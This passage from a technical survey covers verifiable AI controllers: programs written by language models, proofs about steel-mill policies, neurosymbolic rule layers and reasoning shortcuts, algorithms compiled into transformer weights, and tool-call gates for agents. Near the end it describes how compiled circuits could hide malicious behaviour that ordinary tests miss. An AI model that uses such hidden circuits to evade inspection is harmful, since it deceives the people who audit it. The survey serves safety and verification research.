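The racing and Karel results suggest that much of the programs' apparent advantage came from driving more slowly and using fewer inputs. Engineers can make a network do both, so the main reason to use programs in safety-critical work is that they are easier to check.

### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write the programs, with no network to imitate. For the Atari games, Ahmed and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A separate tool turns each screen image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The model receives this list and the permitted actions, but not the rules of the game, and writes a Python program to play it. After each game, the model receives the score and a record of play and revises the program. After 20 games, the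 system keeps the highest-scoring program.

Keeping the best program matters because most revisions don't help. In 72% of the games, the program scored below the best so far. Other systems, such as the one in *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), use evolutionary search. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model visual evidence of how a program failed.

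Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After 100,000 steps of play, the networks scored lower than the programs in all six games. After 20 million steps, the networks scored higher in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Freeway*, but still lower in *Space Invaders*, *Asterix* and *Fishing Derby*. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. They also chose actions faster, taking 11 microseconds compared with the networks' 77. The scores come from the best game in each run, so the programs' average over many games may be lower.

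For simulated robots, the language model writes formulas for useful quantities, such as body posture, and a random search fits the weights that turn these quantities into motor commands. The half-cheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid finished slightly behind its starting point and earned its reward mostly by not falling over. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare these controllers with PPO.

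The gap in capability between programs and neural networks has narrowed since 2018, at least for tasks where software can supply the positions and speeds of the relevant objects. In the racing experiments, the program was slower than its neural-network counterpart on both training tracks, but in half of the Atari games, the program beat a network that had been trained for hundreds of times as long.

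### A steel mill program that was safe but got stuck

An industrial example shows what proofs can add to such a search. In a rolling mill, a hot steel slab passes between rollers repeatedly until it is thin enough. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose three strategies in words, pick one and write it as a program. A simulator scored the program on eight jobs and returned the results for each goal, such as final temperature, so that the model could improve the weakest part.

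The best program from 52 such searches scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. It also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits more often, 13 times in 81 test jobs versus 4 for the hand-written controller. The reward discouraged this, but no safety rule prohibited it.

Siboni and colleagues then checked 174 programs against eleven rules. Z3 proved that every program obeys the three main safety rules: the slab is never rolled too thin, the thickness removed per pass never exceeds the limit, and the requested reduction is never negative. Checking a program took a median of 0.05 seconds.

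Despite these proofs, the best program got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the 3.4 mm limit for one pass, so the program did not order a final pass. It requested a 0.5 mm reduction instead, but the simulated mill ignores reductions under 1 mm. The thickness did not change, so the program repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

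The program satisfied all three proved rules while it was stuck, because a mill that does nothing never rolls a slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues suggest also requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass. A stall in a mill may only waste a slab, but doing nothing in a car or an aircraft can be dangerous.

The checking tool had faults too. An early version used outdated values for code it could not translate, and wrongly "proved" that 63 programs, including the best one, were just constants.

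### Robots that have to see

A robot's program has to call trained networks to find objects, because it has no ready-made list of them. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models write such programs. The programs call a network that picks out a named object in an image, and conventional software that plans the arm's movements. Success rates were highest when the simulator supplied exact positions and people had prepared convenient commands, and they fell as the researchers removed these aids. With only basic commands and a single attempt, no model matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time.

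Fu and colleagues then built an agent that checks the result of each attempt and rewrites its code. It matched or beat the human programs on four of seven tasks. They also compared it with vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. When objects swapped places, the agent succeeded in 12 to 26% of trials and the best network in 17 to 38%. When the instructions changed, the agent succeeded in 14 to 18% and the network in at most 1%. But because the agent rewrites its program during the task, engineers have no fixed program to verify beforehand.

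*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes programs that a coding agent develops on a real two-armed robot. The agent can request human demonstrations and simulations during development, but the finished program stays fixed and runs without the agent. Over eight tasks, such as plugging in a charger and packing shoes, the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials. This is impressive for real hardware, but an 8% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical function, and the team did not prove any properties of the programs.

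One experiment shows how much a program's success depends on its interface with perception. When the agent developed a charger program entirely in simulation, the program failed every trial on the real robot because it could not grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real sensor's blind spots at close range. When the agent could switch between simulation and the real robot during development, its program succeeded in all 30 trials. The team ran each kind of development only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

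### Which tasks have compact programs

Compact programs can balance a pole, play simple arcade games, drive laps of a simulated track, schedule passes in a rolling mill and search a maze. In each case, a few measured quantities are enough to choose a good action. Programs also work for several robot handling tasks, provided that trained networks locate the objects.

Nobody knows a compact program that recognises a pedestrian in camera images or works out what a sentence means. Even VIPER's Pong tree replaced only part of the network, which played from screen images, whereas the tree received seven numbers that other software had extracted from them. Making a humanoid walk is an intermediate case, for which the program-writing methods described here have not yet produced a good short program.

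### Whether a program found by search is compiled

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines formal synthesis as generating programs that are correct by construction. By this standard, the programs in this section are trained components in a readable form, not compiled ones. VIPER and the racing search fitted programs to a network's actions, and the language-model systems selected programs by their scores.

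A program search, like the calculation of the collision-avoidance tables, optimises against an exact description, in this case a reward function and a simulator. But the table calculation finds the best action for every state in its model, while a program search tries some candidates in some situations. The best steel program had the highest score on eight jobs, which didn't guarantee how well it would do on others.

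If a search accepts only programs that pass a verifier, every accepted program has the proved property, however a language model came up with it. Siboni and colleagues' check is fast enough to run inside such a search, but with their eleven rules it would still have accepted the program that got stuck.

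## Logical rules built into a neural network's output

Most of the programs in the previous section needed other software to supply positions and speeds. Neurosymbolic systems connect perception and rules more closely. A neural network converts the input into probabilities for several named concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". A fixed logical layer then uses these probabilities to derive a conclusion, such as "stop". The rule can be short because engineers write it in terms of concepts rather than pixels, and the layer applies it exactly.

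Engineers usually train the network through the layer, using examples labelled only with the correct conclusion. If the system outputs "go" for an image where the driver stopped, the training algorithm adjusts the network until it detects a pedestrian or a red light in that image. This saves a lot of labelling, because a recording of a drive already shows when the driver stopped, while someone would have to mark every pedestrian by hand.

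### Penalties and layers

Engineers can add a rule to a neural network as a penalty during training or as a layer that remains after training. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule that every cat and every dog is an animal. Suppose a network treats the three labels as independent and, given a blurred photograph, assigns 70% to "cat", 10% to "dog" and 40% to "animal".

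| Cat | Dog | Animal | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 16.2% | 28.8% |
| no | no | yes | 10.8% | 19.2% |
| no | yes | no | 1.8% | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| yes | no | no | 37.8% | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 25.2% | 44.8% |
| yes | yes | no | 4.2% | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2.8% | 5.0% |

The network's most likely answer is a cat that is not an animal. The layer corrects this with the formula

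p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z

where q is the network's probability for the combination y given the image x, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations, here 0.562. The answer becomes "a cat and an animal", and no photograph can ever produce a forbidden combination.

A common penalty, the semantic loss, uses the same total to add −ln 0.562 ≈ 0.58 to the training error. The penalty grows as the network gives more probability to forbidden combinations. But the rule is not applied after training, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that even a network whose penalty falls to zero in training may break the rule on new inputs. Only the layer therefore guarantees that the output follows a safety rule, and that output can still be wrong. For example, the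 rule allows "a cat and an animal" even if the photograph shows a cushion.

### What the layers cost

Three yes-or-no labels have eight combinations, but 20 have over a million. Ahmed and colleagues' layer avoids listing them by using a circuit of additions and multiplications, which engineers compile from the rule in advance. The circuit computes Z in one pass, which is fast if the circuit is small, but some rules produce enormous circuits.

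*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids the sum. Its layer changes the network's probabilities slightly so that the most probable answer is an allowed one. If a shape must be yellow and the network gives yellow 30%, another colour 50% and a third 20%, the layer averages the first two to 40% each, then puts yellow slightly ahead, at 40.5% against 39.5%.

When there are several labels, the layer sets them one at a time in an order that the user chooses. Rules derived in advance ensure that no early value leaves a later label without an allowed value. The order can change the answer, although either answer obeys the rule. If the layer sets "cat" first in the blurred photograph, the 70% makes it "yes", and "animal" must then be "yes" too. If it sets "animal" first, the result is "no" because 40% is less than half, and "cat" must then be "no" as well.

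CASPER is much faster than exact layers. Konathala and colleagues tested it on finding the easiest route across 30×30 maps from the game *Warcraft*. They report that exact layers ran out of time and approximate methods produced a valid path less than 7% of the time, while all of CASPER's paths were valid. In Sudoku, CASPER got 66% of boards right, compared with 25% for the best competitor that could handle problems of this size. Other layers correct the output in many small steps, and *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) notes that these steps can take most of the computing time on large problems.

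Rules can improve accuracy when data are scarce, because they supply information that the examples lack. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) found this when classifying cells by their gene activity, but also found a trade-off between tight rules and accuracy. With more data the benefit may disappear. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated tasks with known rules. On the yes-or-no tasks, the most accurate model had not been given the rules, yet it almost never broke them.

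A model that almost never breaks the rules is not good enough for a safety function. However, Buleshnyi and colleagues also found that an exact solver, which repairs a forbidden output by changing it as little as possible, did better than approximate correction layers. Engineers could therefore train the most accurate model they can without rules and use a solver to repair its rare violations, though the solver would add running time.

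### Right conclusions from wrong concepts

The main difficulty is that a network can learn the wrong meaning for a concept without losing accuracy. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts do not match the real ones.

Marconato and colleagues' main example is a simplified driving task with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, so training doesn't correct the mislabeling. Engineers then install the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is crossing.

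| Scene | Network's output | Car | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | stop | **go** |

In the last two rows the ambulance drives at a pedestrian, although both rules are sensible and the layer applies them correctly. The failure falls under wrong inputs in the four-part bound from the first section, but it is harder to find than the perception errors in road vehicles described earlier. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian will normally fail to stop in some test, whereas this network passes every test of the car, even if the tests cover every combination of pedestrians and lights.

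Formal verification can miss the error too. Engineers might prove that the car stops whenever there is a pedestrian, but use the network's own "pedestrian" output to determine when there is one. The proof would succeed because the network never gives that output.

### When shortcuts arise and how to count them

Shortcuts are possible when several combinations of concepts lead to the same conclusion and the network is flexible enough to confuse them. To count them, Marconato and colleagues consider every function α that replaces the true combination of concepts g with another one, α(g), and keep those that never change the conclusion:

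number of shortcuts = (number of α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Here β is the rule, and the 1 stands for the correct function, which leaves every combination unchanged. The formula excludes shortcuts in which the network splits its probability among several readings.

Suppose the training data include every combination. If M combinations lead to the same conclusion, the network can read each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. In the driving rule, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ · 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. If the network also has to recognise green lights, which the rule doesn't use, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 2² · 6⁶ − 1 = 186,623.

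Realistic tasks are larger. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a driving task that infers four actions from 20 concepts. For such tasks, the tool countrss turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all tasks is unlikely.

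The counts also depend on how researchers encode the task. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) disputes a published figure of 5,759 for a benchmark with coloured shapes. That figure is based on eight interchangeable values, but the benchmark has ten values of four kinds, such as colour and size.

Training does not always find a possible shortcut, but Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which ordinary training did. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) compared the learned concepts with the true ones in models that did well on their tasks and found a clear mismatch.

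A system can have 100% task accuracy and 0% concept accuracy. Suppose a network reads two binary digits and a layer then determines whether they differ. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it misreads both digits, but the layer still gives the correct answer. High task accuracy alone therefore does not show that the concepts are right.

### More tasks and more examples

One remedy is to train the network to get more things right. In a toy example from Marconato and colleagues, a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and trains on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The table shows how many ways of reading the four digits fit the labels.

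| What the labels contain | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The sums and the products | 4 | 3 |
| The sums, the products and the comparison | 1 | 0 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Marconato and colleagues state that sums and products together leave only the correct reading. This is a mistake, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 still gets the right sum, 9, and the right product, 20. The comparison rules out the swaps. Two well-chosen extra sums do so just as well, without a new kind of label.

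The same approach works for driving. If engineers train the network on the car's rule and the ambulance's rule together, with examples of every scene, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to three. In all three, the network may be wrong about whether the light is red when somebody is crossing, but that affects neither rule. However, the engineers have to foresee the ambulance before they train the network, and they need examples of what the ambulance should do.

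Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested a new encoding in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* and found that how engineers connect the rules to the network also matters.

### Concept labels and uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. According to Marconato and colleagues, this removed every shortcut in benchmarks with handwritten digits and simple shapes, but not in BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images. Researchers had tried four of the ten remedies they list on BDD-OIA, and none of the four removed every shortcut.

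Concept labels are expensive, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still confuse others. Twenty yes-or-no concepts can form about a million combinations. Another AI model could label them more cheaply, but it would add its own mistakes.

Engineers can also have the network process each object separately, so that the part that recognises pedestrians receives no image data from the traffic light. This would eliminate all 26 shortcuts for the driving rule. However, it usually requires another trained network to find the pedestrians and lights in the image first.

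If shortcuts remain, the system can still flag the concepts they affect. A method called bears trains five to ten networks on the same task and encourages them to find different solutions. One network may output "red light" for a pedestrian while another outputs "pedestrian" for a red light. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. The ambulance's rule could then require it to stop unless the averaged output gives high confidence that nobody is crossing. People can also label the most uncertain images first, so that fewer concept labels are needed.

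A single network usually can't express this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the concepts as independent. Suppose it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" 50% each, to represent that one of them is present but it could be either. The layer then calculates a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises that error and pushes the network towards confidence in one of the two concepts, which may be the wrong one.

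### How the field sees interfaces and assurances

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) rates systems on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurance scale runs from networks that need outside validation to networks whose architecture guarantees a property. Networks that use penalties fall in between. The interfacing scale runs from a network's internal numbers, which people can't interpret, to symbols with an exact meaning.

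Chiatti and colleagues observe that companies already build hybrid products by developing networks for separate perception tasks and combining their outputs with hand-written code. These products work, but errors pass from one module to the next, and nobody can guarantee how the whole system behaves. Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the hardest of the four dimensions for such products. They propose replacing the brittle connecting code with interfaces that training signals can pass through.

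This proposal has a serious drawback for safety functions. Because training passes through the rule, the network can learn shortcuts, which are unintended concepts that still satisfy the rule. A detector trained separately on labelled pedestrians also makes mistakes, but the stopping rule does not influence what it learns. The older modular design therefore seems safer where concept labels are affordable.

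### Joining proofs about a network to proofs about the rest

Even when the inputs have a clear meaning, proofs about a network are hard to combine with proofs about the system around it. Engineers state safety requirements in units such as metres, while networks work with rescaled, unitless numbers. Network solvers cannot handle the rest of the program, and large networks are too much for general proof tools. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. In their language, also called Vehicle, engineers write the network's requirement once, in ordinary units. A compiler translates it for training, for a network solver and for Agda, a tool for writing and checking proofs.

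Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a gusty crosswind. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current reading s and the previous one s′, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways speed, N(s, s′). Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network must satisfy

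|2s − s′ + N(s, s′)| < 1.25

The term 2s − s′ is where the car would be one step later if it kept drifting at the same rate, and N corrects the drift. Sensor errors can shift this prediction by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind can add 1 metre. The car's true distance from the centre therefore stays below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres, which is the edge of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies to the next step. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that any controller that meets the requirement keeps the car on the road.

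It remains to show that the trained network meets it. The network receives positions between −4 and 4 metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Vehicle translates the requirement into the statement that, for all inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the output y satisfies

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25

A solver called Marabou then searches for an exception. If it finds none, the two proofs together show that the car never leaves the road. The solver's proofs about the ACAS Xu networks were not accompanied by a proof like the one in Agda.

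A large part of the system must still be trusted without proof. Agda accepts the solver's result without checking it, and the proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Vehicle can pass only linear conditions to the solver. Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy scenario and note that the method does not easily extend to vision or language, where nobody has an exact definition of a correct answer.

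## Algorithms compiled into transformer weights

A logic layer applies an exact rule to the output of a trained network. Engineers can also build a program into the network itself by calculating parameters (weights) that make the network carry it out. Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers transform each token's numbers separately.

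### From a program to attention scores

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match these layers. Its "select" operation marks the positions from which each position should receive information, and "aggregate" averages a value over those positions. Element-wise functions calculate a new value at each position from the values already there. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns many RASP programs into working transformers.

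This program, in simplified notation, gives the share of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x   = 1 if token == "x" else 0
so_far = select(every position up to this one)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "a x a a" it works as follows.

| Position | Token | is_x | Selected positions | share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
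| 4 | a | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 |

The compiler turns "select" and "aggregate" into an attention layer. Such a layer gives each position j a score sⱼ, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

At position 4 all four scores are equal, so each position has a weight of 1/4, and the average of 0, 1, 0 and 0 is 1/4.

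Element-wise functions such as `is_x` go into feed-forward layers. These often use units that compute max(0, x), like the collision-avoidance networks. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, shows how such units can express exact rules about whole numbers. For example,

max(0, n − 3) − max(0, n − 4)

is 1 if n is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A compiler can build any finite table of rules from thresholds and "and" units like these, though the table may be enormous.

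### What a compiler can do exactly

Tracr's translation is partly approximate. Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers* that it needs a maximum input length and only approximates element-wise functions. Ordinary attention also never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a program should read a single position, and the compiler sets that position's score 10 higher than the others. In a text of four tokens, the position gets 99.99% of the weight. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it gets only 18%, and the rest goes to positions that the program should ignore.

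Yang and Chiang's own language, C-RASP, avoids this problem by restricting what programs can do. A program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To check whether brackets balance, for instance, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The string "())(" has two of each, but its first three characters include more closing brackets than opening ones, so the program rejects it.

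Counting requires only equal weights on all positions so far, which attention can produce exactly. Attention then returns each count divided by the number of positions, which doesn't change which count is larger. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a standard transformer with no limit on input length. On a real computer, rounding would still cause errors in a long enough text, because a given difference between two counts gets smaller when divided by a larger number.

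*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops with a compiler that gives every layer the same weights, so the network can repeat a step until the computation is finished. One program determines whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Once a position's left-hand neighbour has an answer, the network combines that answer with the position's own digit. For 1, 0, 1, the answers are odd, odd, even.

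ALTA also stores feed-forward computations as separate rules, whereas Tracr uses a table of all combinations. Recognising 1,000 five-letter words can be done with 1,000 rules, but a full table needs 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries. ALTA has limited support for numerical work and none for probabilities. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compiled a language that can express any computation, but they had to modify the transformer.

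### Teaching a compiled algorithm to a language model

A compiled transformer can only run its program. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to transfer such programs to GPT-2-large, an older language model. They compiled each program with Tracr, then trained GPT-2 to do three things at once: answer the task correctly, reproduce the compiled network's internal values in part of its own, and predict ordinary web text as before.

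| Task | GPT-2 | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking several kinds of brackets | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Adding whole numbers | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting the letter x | 0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned models in the comparison also trained on web text, but without the compiled network's internal values. Neither method damaged other abilities much. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.5% on a collection of Shakespeare.

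Tracr-Injection's advantage over fine-tuning appeared on unfamiliar inputs, but only in the bracket task. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, it scored 98.5%, against 88.6% for fine-tuning. It scored 2.8% on counting strings three times as long and 0.9% on four-digit sums, slightly worse than fine-tuning in both cases. GPT-2 learned to imitate the algorithm on familiar inputs without acquiring its guarantee, so the result is a trained component, although its teacher was compiled.

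### Exact computation inside language models

In November 2026 several researchers wrote computations into language models without training. Sah built a compiler that adds arithmetic circuits to existing models (*A CPU Inside an LLM*, 2026). One obstacle is normalization, in which the model rescales the numbers at each position by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Neither RASP nor Tracr accounts for this step. Sah's circuits carry a reference value of 1 alongside each number x. Rescaling by λ turns the pair into λ and λx, whose ratio is still x.

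The circuits correctly computed 99.17% of sums, differences and products of numbers with up to six digits in Granite 4.2 3B and 100% in Qwen 3.5 4B. The unmodified models were correct on 16% and 47%. The Granite errors came from rounding and disappeared when the circuit ran at higher precision. Accuracy on 4,392 other questions stayed within half a percentage point of the original, but the modified models took 36 to 49% longer to process a 2,048-token prompt.

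*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) had an AI agent write the circuits instead. The agent added attention heads and neurons to two small models, behind gates that output exactly zero unless the prompt matches a specific template. Circuits for six of the 24 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 20 to 41 points, while a model from the same family almost five times its size scored 35. Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 10 to 33. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, both models' predictions stayed exactly the same.

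The agent also wrote multiplication circuits. It could run the models only on factors of up to six digits, but the circuits scored 100% on factors of up to 20 digits. A standard form of fine-tuning with the same budget scored about 1 to 2% on the lengths the original models could not handle.

Five of the agent's 50 sessions on these tasks ran out of time, and four of the 45 finished circuits had side effects. Rewording the questions reduced one circuit's accuracy to 77%. In Gemma, no multiplication circuit worked alongside the circuits for tracking swapped objects.

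The agent's addition circuits made no errors in tests of up to 30 digits, but they can fail when a carry has to pass through many columns. In 444,444,445 + 555,555,555, for example, the carry passes through eight columns whose digits each add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of this happening in any given run of eight columns is one in 100 million. Random tests will therefore almost never reveal the flaw, but someone who knows about it can trigger it deliberately.

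*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiled a whole story-writing model into the conversational model Qwen3.5-0.8B. An earlier project, QwenPU, built a simulated processor out of added layers and ran a story model on it as a program. That design used about 25,000 of the host model's tokens for each character of the story, while the newer one uses a single token. To make this possible, Chawla and Dhiman trained the story model to use only small whole numbers, which made it worse at predicting text. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB.

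### Test cases for interpretability

Compiled networks have been useful mainly to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers already know the program a compiled network runs, so they can check their methods against it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a method for telling whether two networks use the same algorithm. They coded six transformers in RASP that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. The method recognised variants of the same program. It gave the four sorting programs an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that look for duplicates.

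Compiling algorithms into transformer weights helps safety indirectly, by exposing interpretability methods that don't work. A method that works on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones, which look very different. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) examined networks that language models had designed and written for puzzle games. In these networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

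### Whether a circuit survives further training

Companies keep training their models after the first version, so a safety rule in the weights would have to survive further training. Lehmann's experiments are discouraging. When he continued training written networks with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, their success rate on new levels fell from 50% to 1%. It had already collapsed by the first saved version, after 16,000 steps. With much smaller updates, the success rate still fell to between 22% and 25%.

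Random noise one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight reduced success from 51% to 31%, mostly because it disturbed weights that should have been exactly zero. Lehmann then asked three language models to write weights that tolerate noise. Two succeeded, but PPO made larger changes to these networks and still removed most of their success. These were all small game-playing networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about a circuit inside a language model.

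Engineers could freeze the compiled circuit's weights and train only the rest of the model. But the circuit would still take its inputs from the surrounding layers. If training changed how those layers represent a number or a prompt, the circuit might misread it or fail to activate.

Damage to the compiled weights can also go unnoticed. Shaw and colleagues prove that if part of a program doesn't affect any answer in the training data, some of the compiled weights can change without affecting those answers. A rule for rare emergencies is likely to be such a part.

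### Whether the rest of the model uses the result

Even with an intact circuit, the model can still answer wrongly, because the trained layers process the circuit's output or compete with it. In an early version of Sah's Granite model, accuracy on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly failed. Granite normally reads numbers in groups of up to three digits, but the circuit wrote one digit at a time, and the model misread some results as decimals or split them up. Once the circuit wrote its results in Granite's usual groups, accuracy rose to 70%.

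Chawla and Dhiman's design prevents this kind of misreading by muting the original layers while the story model writes. But the conversational model first has to decide whether the user is asking for a story, and if it wrongly answers "no", the compiled part never runs. A safety rule that depended on such a decision would have the same weakness as the gates in Rivadeneira Quintero's models, which respond to particular templates. In the four-part bound, actions missed this way count as actions that never reach the check.

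Their model does contain one rule that the trained layers cannot realistically override. In ordinary text, it lowers the scores of the special story tokens by about a million, so they never appear. The same method could ban any fixed list of tokens, but this would do little for safety because harmful instructions use the same words as harmless ones. Such a ban also doesn't need to be in the weights, since the software that picks tokens can apply it.

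### A safety rule for a simulated taxi

The circuits that Sah, Rivadeneira Quintero, and Chawla and Dhiman put into language models do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and write stories. The closest example of a safety rule is in much smaller networks. Gross asked two language models to write networks that drive a simulated taxi on a 5×5 grid. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. Storm, a program that calculates probabilities over all reachable states, checked each network and returned the result to the language model if the network did not satisfy the rule.

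All six runs produced a network that satisfied the rule with probability 1, but four of six networks written without the rule also satisfied it. In one run, the first network obeyed the rule but chose the best action in only 38% of possible states. After the language model edited the weights to match a list of best actions, the network chose the best action in 98% of states, but its probability of satisfying the rule fell from 1 to 0. Storm detected the error, and one more edit fixed it.

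The guarantee here comes from checking the network afterwards, which would work equally well on a trained network of this size. The check requires an exact model of the environment, in this case one with 6,880 states, and nobody has such a model for a conversation. *Program-as-Weights* offers a looser kind of compilation for tasks without exact rules. In this 2026 system, one neural network reads a description of a task and generates add-on weights for another. Nothing in that process guarantees that the add-on weights do what the description asks.

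When an exact rule exists, an ordinary program is usually a better way to express it. In Lehmann's games, the four strongest language models solved 97 to 100% of new levels when they wrote Python programs, but only 33 to 56% when they wrote the weights of a fixed network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) likewise found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights. According to *WeightBench* (2026), language models still can't repair large models' weights precisely enough to avoid severe side effects.

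Sah sees a use for compiled circuits where a model must run without outside code, such as on an isolated or heavily regulated system. He also warns that an attacker could use the same technique to hide harmful behaviour. His arithmetic circuits stayed completely inactive on more than 10,000 inputs outside their task. Ordinary tests could therefore miss a malicious circuit of this kind, and inspectors would have to look for it in the weights.

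## Tool-call gates compiled from written policies

Engineers can put a rule for an AI agent in the ordinary software that carries out the language model's requests, instead of in the model's weights, so that further training cannot damage it. These rules often already exist in the written policies that tell staff at airlines, banks and shops what they may do. Several groups now use language models to turn these policies into gates, which block tool calls that break the rules.

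A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, developers give it a list of tools, with the name of each tool and the information it needs. When the model is going to use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as

```
cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "K7Q2MX")
```

A separate program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes another request or an answer. The reservation doesn't change until the program runs the tool, so a natural place for a check is just before that step.

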